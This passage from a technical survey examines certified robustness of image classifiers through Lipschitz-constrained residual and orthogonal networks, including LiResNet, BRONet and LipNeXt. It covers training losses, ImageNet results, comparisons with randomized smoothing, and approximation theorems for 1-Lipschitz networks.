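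−ln [ exp(f_y) / Σ_i exp(f_i + ε_i K_yi) ],

where ε_i is (f_y − f_i)/K_yi, limited to the range from 0 to ε. The sum includes the correct class, for which the added term is zero.

Here ε_i is the radius that the network can already certify against class i, up to the target ε. There are three cases:

1. If the correct class leads class i by enough to certify the full radius, ε_i equals ε and the rival gets the full handicap.
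2. If the correct class leads by less, the handicap brings the rival exactly level with it.
3. If the rival is already ahead, ε_i is zero and its score stays as it is.

The gradient calculation treats ε_i as a constant. Otherwise, the rival's raised score in the second case would equal f_y by definition, so lowering f_i would not reduce the loss.

Suppose the correct class has a score of 5 and three rivals have scores of 4, 3.9 and 0. Let ε be 0.5 and every K be 4, so the full handicap is 2. GloRo sets the abstaining score to 6, which is the first rival's score plus the handicap. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the gradient then pushes down the first rival's score about nine times as hard as the second's. EMMA raises both scores to 5, so the gradient pushes them down equally hard. The third rival's score rises only to 2 and has little effect.

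EMMA is similar to the loss of Tsuzuku and colleagues, which adds the same amount, √2 cL, to the score of every wrong class. EMMA differs mainly in using a separate constant for each pair of classes and in adding less when the network cannot yet certify the full radius. The smaller addition makes the loss less severe early in training, when few images have a useful margin.

### Three architectures compared

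Hu and colleagues' comparison of plain and ordinary residual networks also included LiResNets with the same 256 channels. The table adds their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255:

| Blocks | Plain convolutional | Ordinary residual | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| 18 | Training failed | 60.1% | 66.6% |

LiResNet was the most accurate design at every depth and the only one that improved as blocks were added, though it gained only 1.1 points from 6 blocks to 18. Its lead over the plain network grew from small at 6 blocks to large at 12.

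The 12-block LiResNet scores six points higher than the 6-block ordinary residual network (66.3% against 60.3%), although the two have the same number of convolutions. This supports the view that the usual rule for bounding the skip connection, not the skip connection itself, had held residual networks back. The comparison is not conclusive, because the two designs also place their activations differently.

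On the standard benchmarks, LiResNet improved on earlier certified networks by a wide margin. With extra training images from a generative model, it reached these results at 36/255:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.1% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.5% | 41.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 46.7% | 33.6% |

In the follow-up paper's comparison, the best earlier certified accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet was 24.7%, for sandwich layers. Part of the improvement comes from the generated images. Without them, LiResNet's certified accuracy was 66.9% on CIFAR-10 and 38.3% on CIFAR-100, still higher than that of the earlier designs.

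### The first deterministic ImageNet result

On ImageNet, LiResNet classified 45.6% of the validation images correctly. It certified 35.0% of the images at a radius of 36/255, or about three-quarters of those it classified correctly. Certifying all 50,000 images took less than a minute.

LiResNet gives up much clean accuracy. The 34-layer residual network of He and colleagues had already classified about 75% of these images correctly in 2015. The radius is also tiny for such large images. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by less than 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 255. At a radius of 1, LiResNet's clean accuracy was 18.8% and its certified accuracy 14.2%.

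Hu and colleagues also found that certified accuracy falls as the number of classes grows. This is partly because classification gets harder, and partly because a certificate must hold against the closest competing class, which adding classes can only bring closer. A billion-parameter LipNeXt, a successor to LiResNet, shows both effects at a radius of 1. On a random subset of 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 51.7% and a certified accuracy of 30.0%. On all 1,000 classes, a network of the same size reached 40.2% and 21.1%. The share of correct predictions that were certified fell from 58% to 52%, so most of the drop in certified accuracy came from having fewer correct predictions to certify.

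The ImageNet version of LiResNet has 51 million parameters, and one pass through the training data takes 5.3 minutes on eight H100 processors. In the LipNeXt experiments, training LiResNet with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves time and memory, occasionally produced numbers too large for the format, so Hu and colleagues had to use 32-bit numbers. A likely cause is that the loss includes the product of all the blocks' constants, which can grow quickly. LipNeXt avoids this problem by using orthogonal weights, but keeps the EMMA loss and most of LiResNet's layout.

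### Is it still a residual network?

In terms of what it can compute, a linear residual block is only a convolution written in another way. If a convolution with kernel V keeps the number of channels and the image size, it is also a linear residual block whose branch has the kernel V minus the identity. A plain network of the same shape can therefore compute every function that LiResNet can.

The plain network and the equivalent LiResNet differ in how well they train. At 18 blocks, the plain network did not train, while the LiResNet had the highest certified accuracy in the comparison. When the branch weights are small, a linear residual block barely changes its input, and its MinMax activation only reorders pairs of numbers. Signals and gradients can then pass through the whole network with their norms nearly unchanged.

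A plain network with random weights starts in a much worse position. A large square matrix of independent Gaussian entries stretches a typical difference between inputs by only half the matrix's spectral norm. After 18 such layers, the product bound exceeds the typical stretching by a factor of 2^18, or about 262,000. The details differ for convolutions, but the same effect may explain why the plain network failed. Its margins would be tiny compared with its Lipschitz bound, so reducing the loss would mostly mean shrinking the weights.

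The skip connection may not be needed throughout training. Adding a fixed identity to a matrix does not change the gradient of its weights, so a plain convolution that started at the same kernel, identity included, would learn the same kernel under simple gradient descent with the same step size. The benefit may therefore come mostly from starting near the identity. The skip connection also changes the effect of weight decay, which pulls a residual block towards the identity but a plain layer towards zero. The comparison of the three architectures does not separate these effects.

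Each branch is linear, so it cannot learn the nonlinear correction that the original residual block was designed for. The network as a whole is still nonlinear because MinMax follows every block. A single block does less than an ordinary one, and matching the depth of a two-convolution branch takes two LiResNet blocks, though no extra convolutions. Each block's constant can still be computed exactly, which would not be possible for an ordinary branch with an activation in the middle.

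The follow-up paper reports diminishing returns beyond about a dozen blocks, and suggests that small errors in the bounds compound until the loss regularizes the network too strongly. Even at that depth, LiResNet could not fully fit the CIFAR-10 training images.

### Comparison with randomized smoothing

A stronger practical objection is that randomized smoothing certified more images than LiResNet at the same radius. The follow-up paper compares several smoothing methods with an improved LiResNet, which has additional orthogonal layers and better generated training images. These are certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, with different networks at different radii:

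| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original smoothing method | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| Smoothing with adversarial training | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| Improved LiResNet | 69.5% | 52.2% | 41.7% | 35.1% |

The improved LiResNet beats the original smoothing method at every radius, but the best smoothing methods still beat it by about 10 points at radius 0.25 and 4 to 5 points at radius 1.

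However, the smoothing methods' guarantees are probabilistic, usually allowing a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Smoothing is also slow enough that researchers typically test it on only 1% of the ImageNet validation set. In Leino and colleagues' experiments, smoothing took 36,846 seconds (more than ten hours) to certify the CIFAR-10 test set, while a GloRo network with the same architecture took 0.4 seconds.

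Smoothing may be ahead because its certificates are tighter or because it doesn't constrain the network, which allows a more accurate classifier. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) separates the two explanations by applying both certificates to the same Lipschitz-constrained network, which labels every pixel of an image. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy samples per image to certify more than the Lipschitz bound did, which made it about 2,000 times slower. With fewer samples, any advantage of smoothing must come from the unconstrained classifier. The task and network differ from LiResNet's, but the result suggests that LiResNet is behind at least partly because it is less accurate, not only because its bound is loose.

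Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz bounds can also be combined. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) trained a LiResNet on noisy CIFAR-10 images, smoothed it, and used its known Lipschitz constant to compute a larger certified radius than smoothing alone gives. This brought certified accuracy closer to the network's accuracy under attack. But the combined method still needs many noisy samples for each image, so it is slower than a pure Lipschitz certificate.

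### Why not a transformer?

Transformers surpassed convolutional networks in ordinary image classification, so Hu and colleagues also tested Lipschitz-constrained vision transformers, but these certified fewer images than LiResNet. One obstacle is that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it computes its weights from the same input it applies them to.

The follow-up paper tests a simpler way to combine information from distant parts of an image, a spatial MLP block that adds to each position a learned weighted sum of all positions in the same channel. Since the weights do not depend on the image, the block is linear and its Lipschitz constant is ‖I + W‖, as in LiResNet.

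Adding eight of these blocks after the last convolution raised certified accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by 0.3 on CIFAR-100. Inserting one after every convolution raised it by 0.3 and 0.2 points, while adding eight ordinary dense layers before the head raised it by 3.4 and 2.1. The lack of long-range connections was therefore probably not LiResNet's main limitation on these small images.

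The problem with attention persists. Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

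## LiResNet++, BRONet and LipNeXt: orthogonal layers at ImageNet scale

LiResNet's blocks have no fixed Lipschitz constant, so the training loss has to keep their constants small. Its successors replace more and more of these blocks with orthogonal layers, whose constant is exactly 1. LiResNet++ uses orthogonal dense layers, and BRONet makes most of the convolutions orthogonal as well. LipNeXt makes every weight matrix in its blocks orthogonal and drops the skip connection.

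### LiResNet++: dense layers and Cholesky orthogonalization

LiResNet could not fully fit even the CIFAR-10 training images, so in the follow-up paper Hu and colleagues added eight dense layers with 2,048 units each just before the final classification layer. Each dense layer has about 4.2 million weights but needs little computation, because it acts on a single vector rather than on every position in an image. Large dense layers tend to make ordinary networks overfit, but the limit on the Lipschitz constant mostly prevents this.

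The final version makes these layers orthogonal with a Cholesky decomposition, which writes the matrix VVᵀ as LLᵀ, where L is lower triangular. The matrix W = L⁻¹V is then orthogonal, because

WWᵀ = L⁻¹ VVᵀ L⁻ᵀ = L⁻¹ LLᵀ L⁻ᵀ = I.

This gives the same result as the Gram–Schmidt process, which takes the rows of V in turn, subtracts from each its components along the earlier ones, and scales what is left to length 1. For example, if V has rows (3, 4) and (0, 5), then L has rows (5, 0) and (4, 3), and W has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which are perpendicular and have length 1.

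Hu and colleagues apply this procedure to I + V instead of V, so a layer with small weights starts close to the identity. They call the result a Cholesky-orthogonalized residual dense (CHORD) layer. The table shows certified accuracy at 36/255 as they made one change after another:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| With eight ordinary dense layers | 73.4% | 43.6% |
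| With Cholesky orthogonalization in the neck | 74.5% | 44.9% |
| With CHORD layers in place of the dense layers | 75.6% | 46.5% |
| With better generated training images | 78.1% | 50.1% |

The last row understates the value of generated images, because every network in the table trained on some. Without any, the final network certifies only 69.2% and 39.0%, which is 2.3 and 0.7 points more than the original LiResNet without them. When both networks trained on generated images, the new layers added 5.6 and 5.0 points, so the extra capacity seems to need extra data.

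A separate comparison changed only the method of controlling the dense layers. On CIFAR-10, CHORD layers and the matrix exponential both reached 78.1%, compared with 77.2% for the Cayley transform, 77.0% for GloRo's penalty and 75.6% for SLL. CHORD was the fastest of the three orthogonal methods, at 32 seconds per epoch against 38 for Cayley and 51 for the exponential. Hu and colleagues kept the GloRo penalty for the convolutions, because making those orthogonal would have required computationally intensive Fourier transforms.

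### BRONet: the block reflector

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, found a cheaper way to make convolutions orthogonal. Their block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer multiplies its input by

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V is a trainable matrix with linearly independent columns. To see that W is orthogonal, let P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. This matrix is symmetric, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once:

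P² = V(VᵀV)⁻¹(VᵀV)(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = P.

Therefore

WᵀW = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P² = I.

P keeps the part of a vector that lies in the span of V's columns and removes the rest. Subtracting 2P reverses that part, so W is a reflection. For example, if V is the single column (1, 1), W maps (3, 1) to (−1, −3), which has the same length.

The layer is still the identity plus a linear branch, −2Px. It satisfies the exact condition for a 1-Lipschitz block with equality for every d, because 2 d·Df = −4‖Pd‖² and ‖Df‖² = 4‖Pd‖². The ordinary rule gives a Lipschitz bound of 1 + 2 = 3.

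The formula also resembles that of SLL, which computes x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b). SLL needs a diagonal T because its activation acts on each hidden unit separately. A BRO layer has no activation inside the branch, so it can use the full matrix VᵀV in place of T. It therefore completely reverses every direction in the span of V's columns, while SLL and convex potential layers shrink some of them.

V must have fewer columns than rows. If it were square, P would be the identity and W would be −I whatever the weights. Most versions of BRONet use half as many columns as rows, which also halves the number of parameters. A single BRO layer can't represent every orthogonal matrix, because W is always symmetric. A 90-degree rotation in the plane, for example, requires two reflections.

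### Orthogonal convolutions through the Fourier transform

Making the kernel of a convolution orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal, because neighbouring outputs use overlapping parts of the image. The Fourier transform removes this overlap. It describes each channel as a sum of waves, and a convolution that wraps around at the edges acts on each frequency separately. At each frequency it simply multiplies the vector of channel values by a small matrix. The BRO convolution uses this as follows:

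1. It takes the Fourier transform of every input channel and of the trainable kernel V.
2. At each frequency, it builds a reflection from the transformed V with the formula above. The numbers are now complex, so the conjugate transpose replaces the transpose.
3. It multiplies the channel vector at each frequency by the corresponding reflection.
4. It transforms the result back into an image.

The Fourier transform, suitably scaled, preserves lengths, and so do the reflections and the inverse transform, so the whole convolution is orthogonal. Lai and colleagues add a border of zeros so that opposite edges of the image don't mix, and in most networks they crop the border afterwards. Cropping loses a little of the signal but cannot increase distances.

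Unlike SOC and LOT, BRO needs no series or iteration that has to be stopped early. Lai and colleagues found that LOT could fail to produce an orthogonal layer from a common random initialization, even after 50 iterations. LOT also took almost five times as long as BRO to train in a 10-layer network for CIFAR-100.

Orthogonal layers don't make a network's certificates exact, however. On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation radius of 108/255, a medium-sized BRONet certified 40.4% of the images but classified 62.6% correctly under AutoAttack. The nonlinear layers and the final layers can still shrink the distance between images, and the certificate is computed as if they didn't.

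### The logit annealing loss

Earlier orthogonal networks often used a loss that rewards larger margins without limit. Lai and colleagues argue that this wastes capacity, because a network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot give every image a large margin. Their logit annealing (LA) loss reduces the reward once an image has a comfortable margin:

loss = −T (1 − p)^β ln p.

Here p is the probability of the correct class after subtracting an offset ξ from its score and dividing all the scores by T. The offset pushes the network to score the correct class above the others by a margin, and the factor (1 − p)^β shrinks toward 0 as p approaches 1. They set T to 0.75, ξ to 2 and β to 5. With two classes, the factor is 0.53 at a margin of 0.5, 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.03 at a margin of 2.

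On ImageNet, the new LA loss helped more than the new BRO layer. Lai and colleagues started from their own run of LiResNet++ without generated images, whose certified accuracy was 35.3% at radius 36/255. The LA loss raised it to 36.6%. Replacing a learned downsampling layer with one that takes the norm of each patch raised it to 37.1%, and the BRO convolutions raised it to 37.6%. Six of the convolutions were still not orthogonal, because Lai and colleagues found that leaving the early layers under a penalty, as in LiResNet, worked better.

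### LipNeXt: a block without convolutions or a skip connection

LipNeXt avoids both the Fourier transform and the convolution. Its blocks work on an array X with C channels at each position in the image:

1. Add a learned number to each position, the same for every channel. This gives later steps information about location and leaves the difference between two inputs unchanged.
2. Multiply the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix R.
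3. Move a sixteenth of the channels one position to the left, and equal shares to the right, up and down. The other three-quarters stay where they are. Values that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge.
4. Multiply by Rᵀ, which undoes the first mixing, then by a second orthogonal matrix M, and add an offset b.
5. Take the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels and leave the rest unchanged.

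As a formula, with S for the shift, p for the added positions and σ for the last step, the block is

Z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b).

The shift is the only step that passes information between positions. Without it, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting all the channels lowered it to 67.4%, and Hu and colleagues suspect that this is because doing so loses positional information.

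LipNeXt uses shifts because of a theorem about convolutions that treat each channel separately. With wrapping edges, such a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The argument is short for kernels much smaller than the image. To preserve distances, a kernel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. A kernel with several non-zero entries can be shifted so that only the first and last of them overlap. Their product is not zero, so the kernel is not perpendicular to that copy.

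The published proof has a gap, and the theorem fails for kernels as wide as the image. For example, on a row of four pixels, the kernel (½, ½, ½, −½) preserves all distances even though it is not a shift. This does not affect LipNeXt, which uses only shifts.

The absolute value can reproduce MinMax when combined with rotations. Rotating a pair of numbers by 45 degrees turns it into a scaled sum and a scaled difference. Taking the absolute value of the difference and rotating back gives the sorted pair. Since the block already has learned orthogonal matrices around its activation, applying the absolute value to half the channels would be as expressive as MinMax. Applying it to three-quarters of them worked slightly better in the experiments.

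After the last block, the network takes the length of each channel over all positions. This gives one number per channel and is 1-Lipschitz.

### Training on the orthogonal manifold

CHORD and BRO layers train an unrestricted matrix and convert it into an orthogonal one each time they use it. LipNeXt instead trains the orthogonal matrix directly. Orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, and an ordinary gradient step would move the matrix off it.

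Suppose X is now one of the weight matrices and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to it. The optimizer forms XᵀG and keeps only its skew-symmetric part, A = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2. It then updates the matrix with

X_new = X e^(−ηA),

where η sets the step size. Both factors are orthogonal, so their product X_new stays on the manifold. In two dimensions, this amounts to changing the angle of a rotation by a small amount. (The optimizer also uses running averages of past gradients, as in the standard Adam method. The published pseudocode for this version leaves out the skew-symmetric step, without which the update would not be orthogonal.)

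An exact matrix exponential takes a lot of computation, but training steps are small, so LipNeXt can often approximate it. When the Frobenius norm of the exponent A, which now includes the step size, is below 0.05, LipNeXt uses only the terms I + A + A²/2. For a rotation by an angle θ, this approximation multiplies lengths by √(1 + θ⁴/4), an increase of at most about two parts in ten million below that threshold. SOC uses the same series but needs more terms because it exponentiates a whole weight matrix instead of a small change to one.

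The errors could still add up to about 0.2% over 10,000 steps. At the end of each epoch, LipNeXt therefore replaces every weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one, by setting all its singular values to 1. Leaving this out lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 72.3%.

The optimizer also periodically goes back to an earlier point and takes only half of the path it has covered since. To do this, LipNeXt adds up the exponents of the steps since that point, halves the total and multiplies the old weights by the matrix exponential of the result. It doesn't average the old and new weights because the average of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal. For example, the average of I and −I is zero.

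### Results on ImageNet

These are the results at a radius of 36/255:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | Yes | 49.0% | 38.3% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% |
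| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The largest LipNeXt has the highest accuracy in both columns, but it has about 23 times as many parameters as the best BRONet and leads it by only half a point in certified accuracy. The billion-parameter LipNeXt has slightly lower certified accuracy than that BRONet. However, BRONet gained 3.1 points of certified accuracy from generated images, which LipNeXt did not use. LipNeXt also trains quickly for its size. On eight H100 processors, an epoch takes 8.9 minutes for the billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for BRONet.

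The difference is larger at a radius of 1, where the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii, which is why LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 16 points lower here than in the table. LipNeXt has about 40 times as many parameters as LiResNet, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from the design of the block.

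LipNeXt is also the newest image classifier that Brau and colleagues discuss in their October 2026 survey, so its ImageNet results are probably still the best for a deterministic certificate.

### Randomized smoothing is still well ahead

At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, randomized smoothing certifies far more images than LipNeXt. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) already reported 37% in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) reached about 54% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, more than twice LipNeXt's 22.4%. They used a diffusion model to denoise each noisy copy of the image before classifying it. Their classifier was also trained on a larger image collection, which probably explains part of the lead. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still builds on this kind of denoising.

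If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets a share p_A of the votes, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 1 requires about 97.7% of the votes.

Smoothing still requires a lot of computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), the original method takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours to certify all 50,000 validation images, which LiResNet certified in less than a minute. Smoothing's percentages are also less precise because they usually come from a small sample of these images.

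Faster versions rely on further approximations. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) treats the classifier as linear near each image, which makes certification almost ten times faster.

Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing is itself a Lipschitz method, because for any classifier the function σΦ⁻¹(p) is 1-Lipschitz, where p is the exact share of votes for a class. Some functions with 1-Lipschitz class scores therefore certify about half of ImageNet at a radius of 1, though no one can evaluate them exactly. So the Lipschitz constraint alone does not explain LipNeXt's 22.4%, and the limit must come largely from the architecture, the training or the data.

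### Are skip connections still needed?

In LipNeXt, norm preservation serves the same purpose as skip connections in a residual network. The orthogonal matrices and the shift preserve the length of a gradient, and the absolute value only changes the signs of some of its entries. The gradient therefore has the same length at the first block as at the last. Networks with 128 blocks trained successfully, whereas Hu and colleagues' plain convolutional network failed at 18.

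LipNeXt also does well when its size is similar to that of its predecessors. At 36/255, without generated images, the results were:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet++, 83 million parameters | 69.8% | 40.2% |
| BRONet, 68 million parameters | 70.6% | 40.2% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters | 71.2% | 41.3% |

A deep certified network therefore doesn't need an explicit skip connection. LipNeXt doesn't show that removing the connection helps, because it also changed the optimizer, the activation and the way information moves across the image.

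Lai and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They kept the architecture of LiResNet++, the LA loss and the generated images, and changed only the type of convolutional layer. Memory limits forced them to use fewer layers for some types:

| Convolutional layer | Number of layers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRO | 12 | 78.3% | 49.1% |
| SOC | 12 | 78.2% | 48.9% |
| Linear residual, as in LiResNet | 12 | 78.1% | 48.9% |
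| Cayley | 6 | 77.7% | 48.7% |
| SLL | 12 | 76.8% | 47.6% |
| LOT | 2 | 76.4% | 47.6% |

The top three layers are within 0.2 points of one another on both datasets, although one is a reflection, one is a matrix exponential and one is an unconstrained residual layer trained with a penalty. SLL is 1.3 points behind the linear residual layer on each dataset, a much smaller gap than the 7 to 8 points in Hu and colleagues' earlier comparison. The simplest explanation is that all these layers end up nearly orthogonal, and the method used to make them so matters little.

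The training curves of the dense layers in LiResNet++ fit this explanation. Layers trained with the GloRo penalty started slowly but overtook SLL and sandwich layers after 300 to 600 epochs. Hu and colleagues attribute the delay to the time unconstrained weights take to become nearly orthogonal.

These designs move the identity from the signal path into the weights. CHORD layers orthogonalize I + V, and BRONet adds a fixed identity kernel to V before building the reflection. LipNeXt's spatial step, RᵀSR, equals I + Rᵀ(S − I)R, where S − I is zero for three-quarters of the channels. Having this form means little by itself, because any square matrix can be written as the identity plus something else. A layer's initial distance from the identity may matter, but neither Hu and colleagues nor Lai and colleagues tested that separately.

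Adding an ordinary skip connection to LipNeXt would not settle the question either. Summing a block's input and output can stretch distances, and averaging them can shrink distances, so the block would no longer preserve distances, which is the property that lets it work without a skip connection.

Convex potential layers and SLL instead have their activation inside the branch. Without the skip connection, a convex potential layer would output only −(2/‖W‖²)Wᵀσ(Wx + b), which is constant wherever all the ReLUs are inactive. These layers need the skip connection to carry the signal, however well the network trains.

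## What 1-Lipschitz residual networks can represent

Every design that keeps the Lipschitz constant at or below 1 restricts its layers, and the restriction might also exclude useful 1-Lipschitz functions. Convex potential layers and SLL, for example, must use the same weights on both sides of the activation. If a task needs a 1-Lipschitz function that no stack of such layers can compute, longer training will not help. Whether such functions exist depends on the number of outputs and on which linear maps the network may use besides the residual blocks.

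### From the absolute value to sorting

Anil and colleagues showed that a plain ReLU network whose weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 cannot compute |x|. The gradient of |x| has norm 1 everywhere except at zero, and such a network can meet this condition only if it is linear. A single convex potential layer can compute |x|.

A fold can also sort two numbers. If W is the single row (1, −1)/√2, with zero bias and a ReLU, the layer swaps the pair (a, b) when a > b and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For example, it turns (3, −1) into (−1, 3). This operation is MinMax, so a convex potential layer can compute MinMax with a ReLU even though it cannot use MinMax as its activation.

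### A density theorem for networks with one output

In *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) study residual networks made of explicit Euler steps of negative gradient flows, as in convex potential layers. They prove that these networks are dense in the scalar 1-Lipschitz functions on any compact set (one that is bounded and includes its boundary, such as the set of all images with pixel values from 0 to 1). This means that for any 1-Lipschitz function g with one output and any tolerance ε > 0, some network of sufficient width and depth stays within ε of g on the whole set.

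The proof rests on the Restricted Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which Anil and colleagues had earlier used for MinMax networks. It applies to a family of 1-Lipschitz functions that meets two conditions:

- The larger of two functions in the family, taken point by point, is also in the family, and so is the smaller.
- For any two points p and q and any two values that differ by at most ‖p − q‖, some function in the family takes those values at p and q.

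The family is then dense in the scalar 1-Lipschitz functions on the set. The argument builds an approximation to g from functions that match it at only two points each:

1. For every pair of points p and q, choose a function in the family that equals g at both. This is possible because g is 1-Lipschitz, so its two values are close enough together.
2. Hold p fixed. The chosen function and g are both 1-Lipschitz, so the gap between them changes at a rate of at most 2. Within ε/2 of q, the function is therefore above g − ε. Finitely many balls of this radius cover the set. The maximum of the corresponding functions is above g − ε everywhere and still equals g at p.
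3. This maximum is below g + ε within ε/2 of p. Finitely many such balls again cover the set, and the minimum of the corresponding maxima is within ε of g everywhere.

Residual networks meet both conditions. A linear function plus an offset can take any two permitted values at p and q, since its slope along the line from p to q never has to exceed 1. Running two networks side by side on copies of the input and sorting their outputs with a fold gives their maximum and minimum.

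Murari and colleagues also prove that these networks represent every scalar piecewise affine 1-Lipschitz function exactly. Such a function has finitely many affine pieces and always equals a maximum of minimums of those pieces. The network first computes all the pieces with one linear map, called a lift, then uses folds to select the right one.

This takes more width as the number of pieces grows, but Murari and colleagues prove that the same density holds at a fixed width if norm-constrained linear maps sit between the residual blocks. Depth can replace width because these maps let the network reuse coordinates. It can keep the input, compute one piece, compare it with a running maximum or minimum, then overwrite that piece with the next one.

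### A zigzag that some 1-Lipschitz networks cannot compute

Prach and Lampert prove what looks like the opposite result. They consider the zigzag function

N(x) = x + 1 for x ≤ −½, −x for −½ ≤ x ≤ ½, and x − 1 for x ≥ ½.

It is piecewise affine and 1-Lipschitz, but no network can compute it if every layer is 1-Lipschitz and the activation has only two linear pieces, as ReLU and the absolute value do. The same holds for MinMax.

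The reason is easiest to see with the absolute value. Compare the inputs R and −R for a very large R. The zigzag sends them to outputs 2R − 2 apart, so it preserves almost all of the distance between them. The first unit in the network whose input changes with x computes |sx + b| for some nonzero s, which sends both inputs to about |s|R. The layer therefore loses a fixed share of the distance, however large R is, and later layers cannot restore it. A network that avoids this loss can only compute x + c or −x + c for some constant c.

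The theorem also covers ReLU convex potential layers, even with 1-Lipschitz linear maps between them. Scale W so that its spectral norm is 1. Because ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, the layer equals

(I − WᵀW)x − Wᵀ|Wx + b| − Wᵀb.

This layer is equivalent to a linear map from x to the pair (I − WᵀW)^½ x and Wx, followed by an absolute value on Wx and another linear map that recombines the two parts. Both linear maps have spectral norm 1, so the layer is an absolute-value network of the kind just described.

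The density theorem escapes this obstruction through the lift. The zigzag is also

N(x) = max(min(x + 1, −x), x − 1),

so the network can compute the three pieces x + 1, −x and x − 1, and sort them with two folds. But all three pieces change as fast as x does, so the lift stretches distances by √3. The whole network is still 1-Lipschitz, though a layerwise certificate would charge it √3 and make every certified radius about 42% smaller.

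Measuring hidden vectors by their largest coordinate avoids that problem. The lift then doesn't increase distances, because no single piece changes faster than x. Sorting doesn't increase the largest coordinate difference between two vectors either, and the output is one coordinate. As Prach and Lampert point out, Anil and colleagues' density result for MinMax networks also relies on a constraint in the l∞ norm, not the l2 norm. However, a general gradient step can increase the largest coordinate, so a certificate based on this argument has to restrict the blocks further, for example to sorting.

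The zigzag is not out of reach of residual blocks as such. It equals

N(x) = x − 2 clip(x),

where clip limits its input to the range from −½ to ½. The clip function never decreases and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it is a valid activation for a convex potential layer, and one layer computes the whole zigzag. Prach and Lampert's N-activation is this function with two adjustable turning points. They prove that networks using it can represent every piecewise affine 1-Lipschitz function with one input and one output, even though every layer is 1-Lipschitz in the l2 norm. A function with 10 kinks takes a network of width 2 with 15 linear layers and 20 activations. They leave open what happens with more inputs.

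The impossibility proof concerns the exact function on the whole number line, so it does not rule out a good approximation on a bounded interval. Prach and Lampert tried to fit the zigzag between −3 and 3, using 1,000 points and networks with three layers of 40 units. They concluded that a good approximation with MinMax seems impossible on this interval too, but a training experiment cannot prove that.

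### Are some linear maps out of reach?

A linear convex potential step multiplies its input by a symmetric matrix, whose eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1 when the step length is within the limit. A product of symmetric matrices need not be symmetric, so several steps together can represent linear maps that a single step cannot. But Meunier and colleagues state in an appendix that some linear 1-Lipschitz maps with several outputs are not products of any number of such matrices. They conclude that such steps cannot approximate these maps at any depth.

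This claim is wrong as stated, because three steps are always enough. Any square matrix A has a polar decomposition A = UP, where U is orthogonal and P is symmetric with the singular values of A as its eigenvalues. If A is 1-Lipschitz, the eigenvalues of P lie between 0 and 1. Every orthogonal matrix is in turn a product of two symmetric orthogonal matrices. The 90-degree rotation, for instance, is

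[ 0 −1 ; 1 0 ] = [ 0 1 ; 1 0 ] [ 1 0 ; 0 −1 ],

a product of two reflections. With a ReLU, large biases can keep the relevant units active on a bounded set of inputs, which reproduces these linear steps apart from a constant offset.

Meunier and colleagues give no proof and instead cite an online discussion. The discussion's title is about factoring a matrix into two Hermitian matrices, the complex counterpart of symmetric ones, which is a narrower question. Wathen (2025), in *On complex eigenvalues of a real nonsymmetric matrix*, notes that every real square matrix is a product of two real symmetric matrices. This alone does not answer the question for 1-Lipschitz layers, because it does not limit the size of the factors.

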